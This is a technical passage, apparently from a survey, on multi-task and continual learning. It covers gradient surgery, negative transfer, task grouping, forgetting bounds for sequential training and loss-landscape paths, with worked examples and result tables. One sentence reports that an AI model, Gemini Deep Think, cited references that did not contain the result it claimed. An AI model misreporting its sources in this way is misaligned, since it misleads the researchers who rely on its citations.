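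*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies PCGrad to language models one module at a time. A module is a part of the network, such as the attention block in one layer. The method computes a gradient for each task and splits it by module. For each pair of tasks, it computes the inner product of the two gradients within each module, and projects them only in modules where it is negative. It then reassembles the gradients and sums them.

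Suppose that two tasks' gradients have an inner product of −2 in one module and 3 in another. The total is 1, so ordinary PCGrad changes nothing, while the modular version removes the conflict in the first module. If the inner products are −3 and 2, the total is −1, so ordinary PCGrad alters the gradient in both modules, while the modular version alters it only in the first.

Cai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two language models, both small by 2026 standards, on mathematics and chat. They also trained the models on these two domains plus instruction following. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks.

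| Model and training domains | Plain mixing | PCGrad on the whole gradient | Modular version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all three domains | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

With two domains, the modular version gained 4.3 points over plain mixing on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen, but ordinary PCGrad achieved nearly all of this gain. Working module by module made a larger difference with three domains. The gains were uneven. On Qwen, about two thirds of the improvement came from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. On Llama, the average mathematics score fell from 34.1 to 33.5.

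These results deserve some weight, because Xin and colleagues had left open whether their conclusions hold for reinforcement learning. But in the main comparison, plain mixing used equal amounts of mathematics and chat. Cai and colleagues tried other proportions on Qwen, and none matched the best models trained on a single domain, but this does not show whether the best mixture would match gradient surgery. Much of the gain was in chat, so a mixture with different weights might have achieved part of it.

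Another approach is to avoid training conflicting tasks in the same step. Patapati and Noronha (2025), in *Graph Coloring for Multi-Task Learning*, keep a running average of each task's gradient and regularly compute the cosine between every pair of averages. They draw a graph in which each task is a point and a line joins any two tasks whose cosine is below a chosen negative threshold. A simple procedure colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Training then cycles through the colours, using only the tasks of one colour at each step, until the graph is next updated. If no task conflicts with more than Δ others, Δ + 1 colours are enough, so no task goes long without being trained.

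On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the scheduler reached an accuracy of 65%, compared with 55% for equal weights, 59% for MGDA and CAGrad, and 61% for PCGrad. The best competing method reached 64%, a difference within the margin of error. Combining the scheduler with a method that adapts the size of each task's steps raised accuracy to 67%. Freezing the groups after the first colouring lowered it to 61%. Results on all the datasets were clearly worse when the cosines came from only the latest batch, which fits the earlier point that noise makes single measurements of the cosine unreliable. In a timing test with 40 tasks, the scheduler took 12 seconds, compared with 1,127 for PCGrad and 0.4 for equal weighting.

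It is not obvious why scheduling should lead to a different compromise. Each task normally gets one update per rotation, so with small steps the total change is close to that of one joint step on all the tasks. Any advantage would have to come from larger steps, noise, or the way the groups change during training. The choice of baseline may matter more. Patapati and Noronha deliberately added some auxiliary tasks that interfere with the main ones. Equal weighting gives these as much influence as the main tasks, but a tuned weighted sum could reduce their weights.

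## Why can joint training hurt a task even when a joint solution exists?

A task can suffer negative transfer even when some setting of the weights would serve every task, because training may not find that setting. Training relies on a limited set of examples, and the weights it finds may do worse on new examples of a task than weights trained on that task alone.

In *Model Zoo*, Ramesh and Chaudhari (2021) divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five related classes each. They trained networks with a shared trunk and separate heads on different sets of these tasks. The networks made almost no errors on their training images, so they had found a joint solution for them. On new images, most pairs of tasks helped each other, but the network recognised food containers best when trained on that task alone, and adding aquatic mammals hurt most of the other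 tasks.

### Tasks with different inputs

Two tasks can have nearly the same optimal weights and still hurt each other if their inputs vary along different directions. Wu, Zhang and Ré showed this with linear networks that had a single shared unit. They trained a target task together with one of two source tasks. Both sources had the same optimal weights, which had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the target's. In every task, the inputs varied about 100 times as much along a tenth of the directions as along the rest. The first source shared these high-variance directions with the target, and joint training helped the target. The second source had different ones, and training with it hurt the target when the source had few examples and helped only when the source had many.

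A task's examples determine the shared weights mainly along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so the second source needed many more examples to determine the weights that mattered to the target.

Joint training can miss a joint solution that exists. Suppose the target's desired output is x₁ and the source's is 0.96x₁ + 0.28x₂, so the cosine between their weights is again 0.96. All inputs have a standard deviation of 1, except that x₂ has a standard deviation of 10 in the target task. If the shared unit computes x₁, the target's mean squared error is 0 and the source's is 0.08, so a joint solution exists at a tolerance of 0.08. If the unit uses the source's weights instead, the source's error is 0 but the target's is 0.89, only slightly below the error of 1 from always outputting zero.

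With the same number of examples for each task, the summed error is lowest when the unit computes almost exactly x₁. With 20 times as many source examples as target examples, it is lowest near the source's weights, and the target's error is 0.88, compared with zero if the unit had been trained on the target alone.

Wu, Zhang and Ré prove a sufficient condition for the source task to be useful. It depends on the sine of the angle between the two tasks' optimal weights, multiplied by the ratio of the largest to the smallest spread of the target's inputs over all directions. If this product is at most 1/3 and the source has enough examples, joint training brings the target's weights close to their optimum, apart from an error due to noise in the target's labels. The number of source examples needed rises steeply as the spread of either task's inputs becomes more uneven across directions.

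The condition is strict. The product is 2.8 in the small example and about 28 in the paper's experiment, even for the source task that helped. The theorem also bounds only the error after joint training. Joint training is an improvement only if the target task would have a higher error when trained alone, and that usually depends on how few examples it has.

A wider trunk prevents this kind of harm in a linear network, but a trunk with one unit per task also removes any benefit from sharing, as explained earlier. Wu, Zhang and Ré instead gave each task a trainable matrix that transforms its inputs before they reach the trunk. This raised BERT's average score on five language-understanding tasks by 2.35%.

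### Unequal amounts of data

In the small example, the target task performed worse because the source task had many more examples. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* examines a similar imbalance in real data. The dataset had 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity, but only 800 measurements of hardness and 840 alloys labelled as amorphous (glass-like) or crystalline. Each property had its own head, so the tasks did not contradict each other.

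The study measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions explain. Compared with training on each task alone, ordinary joint training lowered R² from 0.832 to 0.724 for hardness and from 0.897 to 0.842 for resistivity. But one of two joint designs improved results on the third task, raising the share of amorphous alloys that the network identified from 62% to 72%.

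The study then varied the amount of resistivity data and left the hardness data unchanged.

| Resistivity samples | R² for hardness |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

Too much data for one task can evidently hurt another. It is less clear that a moderate amount helped, because a network trained from scratch on hardness alone in a separate experiment in the same study reached 0.868, about the same as the best result in the table.

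The tasks' gradients had an average cosine close to zero, so the harm could not be seen in them. The angle of 66–75 degrees between gradient directions given in the study's abstract comes from comparing two theoretical formulas, and gradients at that angle would not conflict anyway.

Giving the smaller task more weight did not solve the problem. The main comparison multiplied the hardness loss by 65 to offset the imbalance. But each training batch had only 32 examples. If these were drawn at random from the combined data, about 60% of batches contained no hardness examples, and in the rest, one or two alloys usually had a very large effect on the network's weights. Reducing the multiplier to 10 raised R² for hardness from 0.694 to 0.761 in the design that had done worst.

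Adding PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of gradients, raised it further to 0.855, while R² for resistivity fell from 0.874 to 0.852. The study concludes that gradient conflict had been harming the hardness task. That conclusion is doubtful because PCGrad should barely change nearly perpendicular gradients.

Limited capacity may also have contributed. The first layer of the shared trunk had 128 units, no more than the first layer of a network for a single property, and none of the joint methods in the PCGrad comparison matched separate networks on both resistivity and hardness. If the trunk was too small, more resistivity data would have shifted the compromise between properties further towards resistivity.

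### When all tasks share the best predictor

More data for one task can hurt another even when a single predictor is optimal for both. Suppose a classifier must learn whether the answer to a question is + or −. The target task has 100 examples, all correctly labelled +. The source task has 80,000 examples of the same question, labelled by coin flips. Both answers are equally good for the source task, so "+" is an exact joint solution.

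A classifier trained on all the examples together predicts the more common label. The target's examples give + a lead of 100, but the difference between the number of + and − labels among 80,000 coin flips has a standard deviation of about 283. The classifier therefore predicts − about 36% of the time, whereas training on the target alone always gives the right answer.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, prove that joint training can hurt a task even when both tasks have the same optimal classifier. They construct pairs of such tasks, a source and a target, for which training on the combined data leaves an expected excess error of at least 1/4 on the target. This holds however much data the target has, as long as the source has sufficiently more. Training on the target data alone brings the excess error towards zero as the amount of data grows.

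In the coin-flip example, giving each task equal total weight would almost always fix the problem, because the source's labels nearly balance. A separate head for the target would also fix it, though in a real network the source's noise could still affect the shared trunk.

Having many sources makes it harder to know which ones to trust. For example, there might be 10 good datasets with two correct labels each and 10,000 useless ones whose two labels are coin flips. Somebody who knew which datasets were good would have the answer immediately. Without that knowledge, matching labels don't help much, because about half of the useless datasets have them too, roughly 2,500 with two + labels and 2,500 with two − labels. These two counts typically differ by around 70 by chance, so nobody could detect the effect of the 10 good datasets.

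Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a formal version of this idea. For some collections of tasks that share an optimal classifier, no algorithm that uses only the data can guarantee much better results than is possible with the target task's examples alone. But an algorithm that is also given a ranking of the tasks by their usefulness to the target can reach any desired accuracy, given enough tasks.

The result depends on noise. If the shared optimal classifier agrees with the label clearly more than half the time on every input in every task, combining all the data is close to optimal. The original theorem also applies only to very small datasets. At a medium noise level (0.5 on the theorem's scale from 0 to 1), each source can have at most two examples.

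Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, removed this limit and proved a similar result for any number of examples per task. However, their proof needs an enormous number of tasks, such as ten billion for datasets of ten examples at the same noise level. Whether the difficulty remains with a realistic number of tasks is an open question. These theorems show that a shared optimal classifier does not guarantee that joint training helps, but they give little information about how often joint training fails in practice.

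Ramesh and Chaudhari use related mathematics to explain why tasks compete. To predict well on task 1, they train one classifier on the k tasks most closely related to it, including task 1 itself. Leaving out some constants, their bound on its excess error on task 1 is

(1/k) Σ E₁(h_i) + [training error + √(D/(km))]^(1/ρ).

Here h_i is the best classifier for task i, and E₁(h_i) is its excess error on task 1. D measures capacity, and m is the number of examples per task. The number ρ is at least 1 and is larger when low error on the other tasks is a weaker guarantee of low error on task 1.

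Adding tasks increases the total number of examples, km, which lowers the second term. But the added tasks are less and less related to task 1, which can raise both the first term and ρ. More capacity lowers the first term, because one classifier can then do well on more of the tasks, but it raises D.

If all the tasks share an optimal classifier, the first term is zero, but the second still depends on ρ. When the expression in square brackets is 0.01, the second term is 0.01 for ρ = 1 and 0.1 for ρ = 2. This is only an upper bound, so a higher value does not prove that the extra tasks do harm.

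In the image experiments, adding tasks had uneven effects. Accuracy on man-made outdoor objects was good when the network learned 11 tasks. It dropped sharply with the 12th, improved with the 14th, and dropped again with the 17th. Each result came from one network, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

### Choosing which tasks to train together

Some tasks help each other and others do not, so engineers can divide them among several networks. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) used images of indoor scenes to test every possible group drawn from five tasks: labeling objects, estimating depth, finding the direction each surface faces, detecting distinctive points and detecting edges. This took 31 networks for each combination of network size and amount of data. They compared each two-task network with two single-task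 networks that each used half as much computation, so that the totals were equal.

Training on pairs of tasks made performance 1.2% worse on average in a small network of about 4 million weights, but 13.5% better in one with 16.5 million. The pairs that worked well also differed between the two networks, and the correlation between their gains across all pairs was only 0.08. For example, training with object labelling made edge detection 35% worse in the small network and 28% better in the large one.

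With only 5% of the images, the large network's average gain from pairing fell to 2.6%. This contradicts the common expectation that joint training helps most when data are scarce.

Joint training could also help one task while hurting the other. Learning surface directions helped the other task in 15 of 16 cases, but the surface task usually got worse. Standley and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each network, so some of the largest gains, such as 89% for detecting distinctive points, may come from comparison with a poorly trained single-task network.

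They then searched for the best way to divide the tasks within a limit on computation. With small networks, the best grouping beat five separate full-size networks and took half as much computation to run. But finding it required training all the candidate networks first.

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, reduced this cost by measuring how tasks affect each other during a single joint training run. At regular intervals, their method takes a trial step on task i and computes

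1 − (task j's loss after the step) / (task j's loss before it).

A positive value means that the step for task i helped task j. The method averages these values over training and chooses the groups with the highest averages.

On five indoor-scene tasks, networks trained on the resulting groups had a 10.0% lower test loss than one network trained on all five tasks, and a 1.5% lower loss than separate networks for each task. The extra weights from using several networks explain little of the gain over a single network, because the method also beat random groupings by 9.5%. It found its groups 11.6 times faster than a less compute-intensive version of the search by Standley and colleagues. Grouping tasks by the cosine between their gradients worked equally well on these images, though it took longer. So the cosine can help in choosing groups, despite its weaknesses as a test for joint solutions.

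The best task groups also depended on how the networks were trained. Fifty and colleagues trained networks on all 511 combinations of nine face-recognition tasks under three settings. Although the tasks were the same, the groups that worked best at a doubled learning rate had 1.2–3.2% lower accuracy at the normal rate than the best groups for that rate.

Ramesh and Chaudhari's Model Zoo trains many small networks on overlapping groups of up to five tasks, so it doesn't have to choose a single grouping. For each task, it averages the predictions of all the networks trained on it. On the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, it reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for one joint network and 80.7% for separate networks. The method is more likely to select tasks on which the existing networks do badly, but selecting tasks at random still gave 83.6%. Most of the improvement over separate networks therefore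 did not depend on finding compatible tasks.

*Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (Ayman and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) combines gradient measurements with training results. The method first uses gradients to estimate how well a group of tasks will perform when trained together, then improves the estimate with predictors trained on results from a limited number of fully trained groups. It predicted the gains from joint training better than earlier methods and produced better task groups in several fields.

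*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) uses about two dozen training runs to measure how different types of training task affect one another when a language model adapts to a specialised collection of texts. On Qwen3-32B, a mixture based on these measurements raised accuracy on multi-step questions from 22% to 34%, whereas an equal mixture of all the tasks barely improved on the original model. In the neuroscience experiments, one type of task cancelled most of the benefit of the others on two of the three reasoning tests.

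The pattern of help and harm stayed the same across two model families and a 53-fold range of sizes, but changed with the collection of texts. This differs from what Standley and colleagues found for network size, possibly because their networks started from random weights, whereas the language models were pretrained. But size can still matter for pretrained models. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained models on one visual task at a time and tested them on others. The largest group in which every task helped every other had three or four tasks in models with 3 and 7 billion weights, and nine in a model with 32 billion.

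Some methods leave out harmful tasks. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes a training mixture for language models that uses 206 of 309 available tasks. Most of the other 103 had strongly negative effects on almost every task, including one another. Leaving them out protects the remaining tasks, but anyone who needs the excluded tasks must train the model on them in some other way or use a separate model.

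## When a joint solution exists, does training on one task after another reach it?

In linear models, one pass through the tasks usually misses the joint solution, sometimes by a wide margin. If the tasks are repeated or arrive in random order, the loss on all of them falls towards zero. For deep networks, the mostly experimental evidence suggests that plain sequential training misses the joint solution even when it can be easily reached from the first task's weights.

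### Training as projection

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analysed linear models with more weights than any task has independent examples. Many settings of the weights then fit a task perfectly. With two weights and one example, these settings form a line. With more weights, they can form a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set.

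For an example with input x, the gradient of the squared error is a multiple of x, so training moves the weights only along combinations of the task's inputs. These directions are perpendicular to the solution set, because moving within the set changes none of the task's predictions. If training continues until the error is zero, the weights therefore end at the point of the set nearest to where they started, which is their projection onto the set.

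Suppose tasks A and B each have one input of length 1, and their solution lines cross at an angle θ. The crossing point is the joint solution. After training on A, the weights are on A's line at a distance d from that point. Training on B projects them onto B's line, at a distance d cos θ from the crossing. They are now d cos θ sin θ away from A's line, so the squared error on A is

d² cos²θ sin²θ = d² sin²(2θ)/4.

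The error is zero when the lines coincide or are perpendicular, and it reaches its maximum of d²/4 when they meet at 45 degrees. With more weights, two solution sets can meet at several angles. Evron and colleagues prove that every angle must be 0 or 90 degrees to guarantee that learning the second task adds no error on the first, regardless of the labels.

The network wx + b from the first section did not reach its joint solution. Its solution lines, w + b = 1 and b = 1, cross at a 45-degree angle at (w, b) = (0, 1). The first round of training ended at (½, 1). A second round moves the parameters to (¼, ¾) and then to (¼, 1), which lowers the error on the first task from 1/4 to 1/16. Each further round divides that error by four.

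After k fits that alternate between A and B and end with B, the error on A is d²(cos²θ)^(k−1) sin²θ. The table gives this error for several angles, with d = 1.

| Angle | Error on A after 2 fits | Error on A after 20 fits | Distance from joint solution after 20 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.997 |
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.75 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 80° | 0.029 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

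Similar tasks cause little forgetting at first, but repetition removes it slowly. When the two tasks' lines are 1 degree apart, the weights have hardly moved towards the joint solution after 20 fits, yet the error on A is tiny because B's line is so close to A's. For large k, even the worst angle leaves an error of only about d²/(ek), where e is about 2.718. Sequential training can therefore perform almost optimally on both tasks while its weights are still far from the exact joint solution.

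### When one pass goes badly wrong

With many tasks, a single pass can raise the error on an early task much more than training on any two of the tasks would. For example, 100 solution lines can pass through the joint solution, each turned about 0.9 degrees from the one before, so that the last is perpendicular to the first. Each projection shortens the distance to the joint solution by only about 0.01%, so the weights end at 98.8% of the distance d they had after the first task. Because the last line is perpendicular to the first, the weights are now that same distance from the first line, and the error on the first task has risen to 0.975d².

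Someone monitoring the training would have seen no sign of this, because just before the network trains on each new task, its error on that task is only about 0.00025d². These errors are small on average whatever the order of the tasks. By Pythagoras' theorem, each projection lowers the squared distance to the joint solution by the squared length of the step, which is the error on the new task before training. These errors therefore add up to at most the squared starting distance. This bound does not cover errors on tasks the network has already learned.

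In this example, the average error over all 100 tasks is about half of d², because the network has forgotten less of the more recent tasks. Evron and colleagues construct a worse sequence, in which most of the solution sets lie close to the first and the last is almost perpendicular to them. As the number of tasks grows, the average error approaches its largest possible value, and the network forgets nearly everything. The tasks still have a joint solution, so the forgetting is not caused by a contradiction between them or a lack of capacity.

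### Random and repeated tasks

This failure depends on a carefully chosen task order. If each task is instead drawn independently at random from the same collection, the next task is typical of the whole collection, so the Pythagoras argument also limits the error on typical tasks. Averaged over k fits from a starting distance d, the expected error is at most d²/k. Proving that the final weights do about as well as this average is harder.

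Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that forgetting falls in proportion to 1/k under random orders, but their bound grew with the number of weights, which makes it weak for large models. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) proved a bound that does not depend on the number of weights but falls more slowly, as 1/k^(1/4). They also proved that forgetting fades in long random sequences even when no task repeats.

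*Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, by Dereziński and Dong (2026), proved a rate of 1/k^(3/4). The Kaczmarz method, a 1937 procedure for solving linear equations one at a time, performs the same projections as sequential training. Their later paper, *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026), proved a rate of 1/k, which depends on neither the number of tasks nor the number of weights. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing 1% forgetting takes 100 million fits at the 2025 rate, about 460 at 1/k^(3/4) and 100 at 1/k.

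The AI model Gemini Deep Think connected the problem to a branch of functional analysis, but the references it cited did not contain the result it claimed. Dereziński and Dong then gave the idea to another model, ChatGPT Pro, which proved the result.

Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, give a simpler proof. Both proofs compare a run with copies of itself that each leave out one task. Because the tasks are drawn independently, each copy behaves on average like a run that is one task shorter. The comparison shows that, after k tasks, one more task can reduce the squared distance to the joint solution by at most a constant times d²/k. By the Pythagorean theorem, this reduction equals the expected error on a random task.

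Schliserman and Koren prove that the expected average error over the tasks seen so far is at most 20d²/k after k fits, if the data are scaled so that a task's error never exceeds the squared distance to its solution set. The error can never exceed d², so this bound is informative only after 20 fits. They prove a similar bound, with an extra logarithmic factor, for linear classifiers.

Another way to reduce forgetting is to penalise large changes to the weights. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) reached the 1/k rate by strengthening this penalty as training goes on, which was far better than any rate then known for plain training. The 2026 proofs show that plain training achieves the same rate, so the penalty is not needed to reach it. No method can guarantee a better rate for the average loss over the whole collection, partly because the random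 draws may have missed some tasks so far.

Repeating the tasks in a fixed cycle also drives forgetting to zero, but it can take longer than drawing them at random. For 100 tasks, Evron and colleagues' 2022 lower bound implies that some collections still have an average error of about 0.015d² after 101 cycles (10,100 task visits). With 10,100 random draws, Schliserman and Koren's bound guarantees an expected error of at most 0.002d² for every collection.

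For other collections, a cycle is better. Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, studied cycles in which each task is a single equation. If all the inputs have length 1, the total squared error after k cycles is at most

(r − 1)·C·d²/k,

where r is the number of independent inputs and C is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between all pairs of inputs. If the inputs are all perpendicular, C is zero and one cycle solves every task. With 100 such tasks, 100 random draws would miss about 37 of them. A cycle is therefore a good choice when the tasks have little to do with one another, and random order is safer when nobody knows how they are related.

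### A learner that never forgets

Repetition is necessary in the two-line example because the network keeps only one point of A's solution line. A learner that remembered the whole line could go straight to the crossing when it learned B. Peng and colleagues turn this idea into what they call the Ideal Continual Learner.

The learner keeps a set of weight settings instead of one. It starts with K₀, the set of all possible settings. For each task t, it computes

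K_t = the settings in K_{t−1} with the lowest loss L_t.

If all the tasks share a minimiser, this learner never forgets, which can be shown by induction. Suppose K_{t−1} contains exactly the settings that are optimal for every earlier task. By assumption, at least one of them is also optimal for task t, so the lowest value of L_t within K_{t−1} is its lowest value anywhere. K_t consists of the settings in K_{t−1} that reach this value, so it contains exactly the settings that are optimal for all t tasks.

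The final set therefore contains exactly the joint solutions. As explained in the first section, these are also the minimisers of any positively weighted sum of the losses, so the ideal learner and joint training have the same solutions. Peng and colleagues use this to address a dispute about whether joint training sets the standard for continual learning. It does under their assumption that the tasks share a minimiser, at least for the training losses. Without a shared minimiser, the recursion favours the earlier tasks, and the equivalence generally fails.

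The difficulty is storing the set of settings that are optimal for every task so far. If the learner discards one of them, the next task may have that setting as its only minimiser, and the only joint solution is lost. To be safe against every possible next task, the learner must keep the whole set or equivalent information, such as all the earlier data and losses. But a learner with all the earlier data could train on all the tasks jointly instead.

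In linear regression, the set of solutions to a task can be described briefly. If a model has 1,000 weights and the first task has 10 independent examples, the learner can store one solution and the 10 directions in which the weights must not move. Peng and colleagues show that an existing method, orthogonal gradient descent, does essentially this. It removes from each new gradient the part that would change the model's outputs on earlier tasks, and in linear regression it reaches a joint solution in one pass. The solution set of a deep network is curved and has no known short description, which is why Peng and colleagues call their learner "ideal".

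The argument for storing everything covers the worst case. A learner that knows something about the tasks to come could safely discard more.

### Why checking for a joint solution is hard

The ideal learner also assumes that the solution sets intersect, and checking this can be extremely hard even when each set is simple. Consider a logic puzzle with many true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Deciding whether some assignment meets all the conditions is a standard NP-hard problem.

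To turn the puzzle into tasks, let a weight of 1 stand for true and −1 for false. The loss (w₁² − 1)² is zero exactly when w₁ is 1 or −1. The loss

(w₁ − 1)²(w₂ + 1)²(w₃ − 1)²

is zero exactly when at least one of the three alternatives above holds. With one task for each variable and one for each condition, a joint solution exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone can solve each task separately at a glance, so the difficulty lies entirely in the intersection. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude from the hardness of such intersection problems that optimal continual learning is NP-hard in general.

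Peng and colleagues' statement that the problem is hard even for polytopes, mentioned in the first section, depends on what has to be computed. If each polytope is given as a list of its faces or corners, linear programming can quickly decide whether the polytopes share a point. Computing a full description of the region they share can be hard, and the ideal learner would have to store that description.

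Peng and colleagues also write that assuming a shared minimiser avoids the hardness. This is true for linear regression, where projections find one, but not in general, because knowing that a puzzle has a solution does not make the solution easy to find. A fast method that solved every solvable puzzle would also show which puzzles are solvable, since one could run it and check its answer.

These results concern the hardest cases, and real tasks may be much easier.

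### Straight paths in deep networks

Joint training of deep networks often finds weights that do well on all the tasks. In 2020, Mirzadeh and colleagues studied where these weights are relative to the weights that sequential training finds. They used handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle for each task, and CIFAR-100 images split into tasks of five classes.

They first trained a network on task 1, which gave the weights ŵ₁. From ŵ₁, they trained either on task 2 alone, which gave ŵ₂, or on both tasks, which gave the joint solution w₂*. Joint training usually starts from random weights, but starting both runs from ŵ₁ ensured that the two solutions differed only because of what happened after task 1.

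They then measured the loss along straight lines between these points, at the weights

ŵ₁ + α(w₂* − ŵ₁), for α from 0 to 1.

Task 1's loss stayed low all the way from ŵ₁ to w₂*, and task 2's loss stayed low all the way from ŵ₂ to w₂*. But task 1's loss rose between ŵ₁ and ŵ₂. The same pattern held for sequences of up to 20 tasks.

In linear regression, such paths always exist because the weights after task 1 and the joint solution both lie in task 1's flat solution set, so the straight line between them does too. The experiments suggest that deep networks can behave similarly over a fairly large region. They also show that the first task's weights were not a bad starting point for reaching a joint solution.

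When joint training on CIFAR-100 started from different random weights, a barrier of high loss separated its solution from ŵ₁, though on the digits the loss stayed low along the path between them. The tasks also had to have something in common. Mirzadeh and colleagues used digits as the first task and pictures of clothing as the second. The more noise they added to the clothing pictures, or the more labels they randomly changed, the higher the loss rose between ŵ₂ and the joint solution.

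Later theory supports part of this picture. Evron and colleagues analyzed the linear case exactly in 2022, and *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* extended the projection approach to a class of deep networks. Neither result shows that straight low-loss paths exist in deep networks generally. The direct evidence for such paths comes from small image networks and may not carry over to the language models of 2026. A related question is whether separately trained specialists can be averaged, since the average of two networks lies on the straight line between them.

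### Curvature and its limits

Mirzadeh and colleagues explain the paths by the curvature of the loss. Near ŵ₁, task 1's loss is almost level, so the increase caused by a small change Δ in the weights is approximately

½ΔᵀHΔ,

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in every direction. A move of length 1 in a direction with curvature 0.01 raises the loss by 0.005, while a move half as long in a direction with curvature 10 raises it by 1.25. This explains why distance was a poor guide to forgetting. After five tasks, the sequentially trained weights were closer to ŵ₁ than the joint solution was, but they did much worse on task 1.

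If the loss stays low along a path and the curvature does not change abruptly, the path must start in a direction of low curvature. To test this, Mirzadeh and colleagues estimated the 50 directions of highest curvature at ŵ₁ for the rotated digits. The step to the joint solution was nearly perpendicular to all of them, while the step to ŵ₂ lay partly along them.

That result came from five passes over each task's data. With 20 passes, both steps again started in directions of low curvature, but the network still forgot task 1 at ŵ₂, so the curvature must have changed along the way. Low curvature at the start is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, and a method that measures curvature only at the old solution can fail to predict it.

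Their own method, MC-SGD, checks the whole path instead. For each new task, it first trains on that task alone to get weights ŵ_t. It then searches for weights w that keep the loss low at several points along two straight lines. It uses a few stored examples to measure the loss on earlier tasks along the line from the previous combined solution to w, and it measures the loss on the new task along the line from ŵ_t to w.

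The table shows the average accuracy in percent after 20 tasks. The methods that use a memory store one example per class for each task. In the first benchmark, each task shuffles the pixels of the digits differently.

| Method | Shuffled digits | Rotated digits | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 44.4 | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| Replay of stored examples (ER-Reservoir) | 72.4 | 69.2 | 46.9 |
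| Stable SGD | 80.1 | 70.8 | 59.9 |
| MC-SGD | 85.3 | 82.3 | 63.3 |
| Joint training | 89.5 | 89.8 | 68.8 |

MC-SGD closed between 81% and 91% of the gap between plain sequential training and joint training. The contribution of the straight paths is harder to determine. Stable SGD stores no examples and relies on training settings such as a shrinking learning rate, which MC-SGD also used to find each ŵ_t. The replay method stored examples but did not use those settings. The comparison did not include replay with Stable SGD's settings, which would have been a fairer test of the paths.

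## When no joint solution exists, is joint or sequential training better?

Whether joint or sequential training is better depends on how we score the result. In the one-weight example, the losses are (w−1)² for task A and (w+1)² for task B. Equally weighted joint training ends at w = 0, and sequential training on A and then B ends at w = −1. Two separate networks end at w = 1 for A and w = −1 for B.

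| Score | Joint | Sequential, A then B | Two separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Loss on the worst task | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Loss on the latest task | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Joint training has a lower average loss than sequential training because it minimises that average. Both results are Pareto optimal, so choosing a score means choosing a point on the Pareto front. Using a separate network for each task does better than either, but it takes twice as many weights, and someone has to know the current task to pick the right network.

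Sequential training often hurts the worst-performing task most. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) trained language models on three puzzle families in turn, for 240 steps each. Sequential training did worse than the paper's joint method on the worst-performing of nine tasks, and its results varied noticeably with the order of the families.

For a system that keeps learning while in use, a better score may be its loss on whichever task is current, averaged over time. This score depends on how long each task lasts and how quickly the network adapts.

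### Taking turns

Suppose that the two tasks alternate, and that each turn moves w a fraction η of the way to the current task's optimum. The weight settles into a cycle, with w = x after each turn on A and w = −x after each turn on B. A turn on A starts at −x, which is 1 + x away from the optimum at 1, so

−x + η(1 + x) = x, and therefore x = η/(2−η).

| η | x | Loss on A after a turn on B | Loss on B after a turn on B | Average |
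|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 1.78 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00003 |

Training fully on each task in turn moves the weight back and forth between the two tasks' optima, while short turns keep it close to the joint compromise. Joint and sequential training are therefore two ends of one scale, the length of each turn. A joint run that draws each batch from a single task also alternates between tasks, but rapidly.

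*Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2015) describes the same behaviour for sums of many losses. If the step size is small and constant, the weights typically settle into a cycle whose size is roughly proportional to the step size. If the steps shrink over time, the cycle can shrink to a minimum of the sum.

Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, prove how fast sequential training approaches the minimum of the joint loss for linear classifiers. Their result covers the case where no classifier gets every example right, though each task may be solvable on its own. If the tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, the squared distance to the minimum falls roughly as (ln J)²/J² after J cycles. The proof requires smaller steps when J is large, and also when there are more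 steps on each task before switching, so that the weights don't move far on any one task.

To compute the loss on the current task, let each training step move w a tenth of the way to the current optimum, and record the loss before each step. A turn of N steps then has η = 1 − 0.9^N, and the average loss over the turn is

4η / [0.19·N·(2−η)].

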